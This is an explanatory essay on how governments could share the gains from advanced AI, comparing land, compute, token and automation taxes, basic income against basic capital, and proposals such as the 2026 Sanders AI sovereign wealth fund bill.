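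Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, also mention a proposal to base each company's tax on its sales in the country instead of where its machines are. A company that built its factories elsewhere would still owe tax on what it sold there. This seems more practical than a worldwide tax, at least for America or the European Union, because few companies would give up such large markets. It would do much less for a country whose people had little to spend.

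### Taxing what stays put

A tax on land can't drive it abroad or reduce the amount of it. However, only about 5 percent of income comes from natural resources. If the government took all of that in the $30 trillion economy, it could pay each adult about $5,800. It couldn't take more, because nobody would want to own a field that cost more in tax than it earned in rent. The tax office would also have to value the field separately from its irrigation system.

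The share could rise a great deal if robot factories and solar panels eventually covered the land, so a land tax could become much more important. *Korinek & Lockwood — Public Finance in the Age of AI*, a summary on a site that favours land taxes, says the two economists would extend the principle to other things that are valuable because nobody can make more of them, such as radio frequencies and unique datasets. They would tax the income from these heavily and spare the normal return on investment.

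Governments could tax AI itself through its chips, its electricity or its tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Electricity is the easiest to measure, since the meters already exist. *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood's shorter account of their work, adds that governments should distinguish final services from productive investment. A tax on a chatbot that someone uses for fun is an ordinary consumption tax, but taxing the same model when it designs turbines would make turbines more expensive and slow growth.

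A token tax could raise useful money for a while, but Growiec and colleagues expect it to become irrelevant. In their model, software can be copied freely, so it becomes abundant, and nearly all income goes to the owners of the chips and robots it runs on. This outcome depends on competition. If only one company had a model that could do the best work, it could keep charging a high price for each token, and the tax would collect some of that profit.

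A state could raise money before data centres and robots are built by selling permits to build them. Growiec and colleagues describe a plan by Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project in which countries agree to cap the production of compute and robots. Companies bid for tradable permits, and every citizen receives part of the proceeds. The construction of a data centre is harder to hide than the profits it later earns, but the plan works only if nearly every country that could build one takes part.

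### A cheque or a share?

With a universal basic income, the state pays everyone the same amount whether or not they work. A negative income tax pays less to people who earn more. If the full payment were $12,000 and the state withdrew 50 cents for each dollar of pay, someone without a job would receive $12,000, someone earning $10,000 would have $17,000 in total, and the payment would stop at $24,000 of pay. Alex Imas likes the negative income tax because it would protect people as soon as it became law. It would also suit the "messy middle", because nobody would have to prove that AI took their job. If wages vanished, everyone who had lived on them would receive the full payment, as with a basic income.

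Imas worries about who pays the money in both cases. He said in the debate with Patel that people can now turn their own labour into income, and that depending on an elected official for basic needs instead would be "really dangerous". He thinks people would be safer with universal basic capital, which gives them shares of their own. A government could still confiscate the shares, but it would have to take people's property rather than just stop sending cheques.

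Shares also have problems. They wouldn't help someone who lost a job six months after the scheme began, and someone has to choose which companies to buy. Patel asked what would happen if Anthropic became worthless and a robotics company took over its business. A fund that bought the whole market would avoid most of this risk. Trammell suggested that the government raise money with a broad tax, such as one on consumption, and use it to buy shares at the market price. That would be fairer to investors than taking shares from a few well-known companies, and less likely to deter people from founding new ones.

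People would also have to keep their shares. If they could sell them, those who needed money would sell to richer people, and ownership would become concentrated again. Growiec and colleagues therefore think that nobody should be able to sell or accumulate shares. But shares that people can't sell look more like a government pension, which weakens Imas's argument that they would be private property.

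A state could also give people compute to use or rent out. Unlike a share in a company that reinvests, a chip quickly loses value. If chips lost 30 percent of their value each year, $10,000 of them would be worth less than $1,700 after five years, so someone would have to keep replacing them out of the rent.

Payments from an investment fund also start small. A fund that spends 5 percent of its assets each year would need $48 trillion to pay every adult $9,200 a year. A tax could fund the same payments in its first year. It therefore makes sense to use tax-funded cash payments in the early years while a public fund grows. Imas suggested this when he said governments would probably end up with several layers of support.

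### Why the rankings differ

Growiec and colleagues compare these instruments in a single model. Machines need hardware and instructions, and the instructions can come from people or AI. When AI can do all essential work, hardware becomes the scarce input and its owners receive nearly all income. The table lists the effects they find after full automation alongside the main ways each scheme could fail.

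| Instrument | Long-run effect on income inequality | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Basic capital | Lower, and wealth inequality falls too | People sell their shares, or the fund picks the wrong ones |
| Capital tax paid out as cash | Lower | Capital leaves, or owners lobby to freeze the payment |
| Compute and robot permits, paid out as cash | Lower | Companies build where they need no permit |
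| Land or energy tax, paid out as cash | Somewhat lower | The resources earn too little |
| Consumption tax, paid out as cash | Somewhat lower | Large fortunes keep growing |
| Token tax, paid out as cash | Unchanged | AI software earns too little of the income |

Whether equal cash payments narrow the income gap depends on how they are funded. If one person has $1 million a year in capital income and another has nothing, giving each $10,000 leaves them $1 million apart. A 20 percent tax on capital income narrows the gap to $800,000. The payment must also grow with capital income, because a fixed sum would soon be trivial in a fast-growing economy. If people receive shares instead of cash, their income grows with capital income automatically.

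The ranking follows fairly directly from the assumptions. In the model, taxes don't reduce saving, and without a policy the relative distribution of capital stays the same, whereas Trammell and Patel expect patient savers to own a growing share. The model also assumes that AI remains under human control. It helps identify which income will be worth taxing, but it can't show how high the tax should be.

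Other models reach different conclusions because they describe an earlier stage. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), the same three economists find that a government should tax traditional capital and subsidise AI. They assume that office workers earn more than manual workers, and that the government wants to narrow this gap without driving office workers into less productive jobs. Traditional machines widen the gap, whereas AI narrows it. The case for a subsidy would disappear once AI had pushed office workers' pay below manual workers' pay, and they say taxing AI might then be better.

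*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which people still build the AI. The builders' wages rise faster than national income, while wages fall for workers whom AI can replace. A tax on the builders can compensate those workers and still leave everyone better off. If the aim is only to keep those workers at their old standard of living, the tax rate rises at first and then falls, because the builders' pay grows so much that a smaller share of it is enough. If the aim is for everyone to gain equally, the rate has to keep rising.

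When a monopoly sells the AI, its early profits are too small to compensate the people who lose out, so the state still has to tax well-paid engineers. Later, the profits alone are enough. This result is probably more useful than the table for the next few years, but the tax on engineers would raise nothing once AI could build AI.

### Would support create dependence?

City Journal argues that the remedies could create the underclass they are meant to prevent, using the word as it was used in the 1980s debates, for people who live on welfare although they could work. An income funded by AI would make it easier to live that way and discourage people from leaving welfare. The article notes that small cash programmes reduce work a little, and argues that larger ones reduce it more. By contrast, a tax credit that rewards low-paid work has brought more single mothers into jobs.

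Trials support the claim about small programmes. In an American trial led by the economist Eva Vivalt, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group that received $50 a month, and their labour market participation was 2 percentage points lower. Growiec and colleagues write that trials in several countries had limited effects on work and improved well-being, and that no country has introduced a permanent basic income.

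Alaska comes closest, having paid almost every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found no fall in total employment, although more people worked part time. But the dividend is far too small to live on. It has also depended on who was in power, as Imas would expect. In 2016 the governor cut it roughly in half when oil revenue fell.

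Neither case can show what would happen in a world without work. Vivalt's participants could go back to full-time jobs when the money stopped, and nearly everyone around them was still working. The trial couldn't test what people do with decades of free time, whether landlords raise rents when every tenant has more money, or how long voters would support the payments.

City Journal's objection therefore depends on whether there are jobs to give up. The article assumes that people's wants are infinite, so there will always be new work for displaced workers. If that is true, its concern about large payments that stop when someone takes a job is justified. After AGI, a basic income might keep many people from working, but if nobody would pay them a living wage, refusing the money wouldn't make them independent. A sensible scheme would reward work while wages are decent and become more generous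 as wages fall.

### Protecting jobs instead

City Journal proposes some retraining and making workers cheaper to employ by removing rules that add to labour costs and make it harder to change jobs. This could help many people before AGI, but it couldn't save a job that a machine did for a few dollars, since cutting a worker's cost by 20 percent makes no difference if the machine costs 95 percent less.

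A tax could slow automation directly. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue that competing companies automate more than is good even for their owners, because workers who lose their pay spend less. Suppose a worker costs $100, AI can do the job for $30, and the worker's lost pay reduces spending on the industry's products by $35. In an industry of ten equal companies, the one that automates saves $70 but loses only $3.50 in sales, while the other nine together lose $31.50. Every company has the same incentive, and with these numbers they can automate nearly twice as much as would be best for them jointly.

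Of the six remedies the paper compares, only a tax on each automated task fully solves this problem. The right tax here is $31.50, which equals the harm to the other companies. A tax on profits doesn't change whether a company automates, because a company that keeps 80 percent of its profit still wants the largest profit possible. Basic income supports the workers but gives companies no reason to keep them. Retraining workers and giving them shares solve the problem only partly.

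In the basic version of the model, wages are fixed, AI doesn't increase output, and owners spend none of their profits in the industry. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax these assumptions and still find too much automation. But the harm is smaller if owners spend or invest their gains, and Imas and Trammell both expect them to. The tax would also be hard to administer. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that sceptics doubt whether governments could define a robot tax. A tax on replacing workers would also miss companies that never employed any.

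Even a well-designed tax would probably delay job losses more than prevent them. Trammell and Patel argue that as long as wages keep rising, the profit from replacing people rises with them. The delay could still be valuable if people used it to acquire capital with savings from their wages. To help people do this, Trammell and Patel suggest letting banks invest small savers' deposits more freely and making it easier for fast-growing companies to sell shares to the public.

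### What politicians and AI companies have proposed

The largest proposal of 2026 is the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced on 18 June. Companies with more than $200 million a year in AI sales would pay a one-time tax of half their stock into a public fund. According to Fortune (2026), Sanders values the fund at $7 trillion and expects a 5 percent dividend, which would pay every American about $1,000 a year. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would represent the public. Tom's Hardware reports that the commission would control half the voting shares and could block decisions that hurt the public.

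The bill had no number in June, when Roll Call (2026) judged it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, someone will have to introduce it again. But the idea is popular. In a survey reported in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026), 69 percent supported making AI companies hand over half their stock. Vice President JD Vance has said that President Trump also supports giving Americans a stake in AI companies, but prefers "pre-distribution", sharing out ownership in advance, to sending people cash.

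Critics quoted by The Center Square expect the bill to drive AI companies abroad. If the tax were imposed only once, companies would have little reason to leave afterwards, since they would already have paid. But investors would have to believe that it wouldn't be repeated. Patel pointed out in the debate that America's income tax also began at a low rate.

Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, argues that a government that owned half an industry would have a strong reason never to let it fail. It would also have a reason to regulate lightly, because any rule that lowered profits would lower the dividend. A fund that owned shares across the whole market would reduce both temptations, since no single industry would supply most of its income. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects that AI companies differ too much from the industries behind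 the funds in Norway and Alaska, partly because AI companies, unlike oil fields, can move.

AI companies have made vaguer proposals, supporting kinds of tax without offering bills or rates. Jackson and Kanik quote OpenAI's 2026 call for more revenue from capital, including higher taxes on large capital gains, corporate income and perhaps lasting profits from AI. They also quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in 2025 that the answer would involve "taxes on people like me, and maybe specifically on the AI companies". Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that companies may welcome a public stake as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. Even so, the public could gain if it got the shares cheaply enough.

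Governments would have to change more than taxes and dividends. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) lists eight challenges: inequality, education, political stability, macroeconomic policy, competition, intellectual property, the environment and global governance. Much social insurance also depends on having had a job. People earn pensions over decades of work, and in many countries health benefits come with employment, so someone who never got a first job could miss out on both.

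People can also share in the gains through lower prices, which depend on competition and intellectual property rules. A drug that AI discovers may cost almost nothing to make, but a patent lets its owner charge thousands of dollars for it. Korinek suggests reconsidering how much protection inventors need when machines do the inventing. Shorter patents would lower the drug's price sooner for anyone who needed it, without requiring taxes or government payments, but they wouldn't provide income for rent and other expenses.

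Korinek considers sharing between countries much harder than sharing within them. A national government can tax its winners to compensate its losers, but no institution does this for the world on a large scale. Sanders's fund would send its dividends to Americans, so a call-centre worker in Manila who lost a job to an American company's AI would get nothing from it. The Philippine government couldn't tax the company's shareholders in California.
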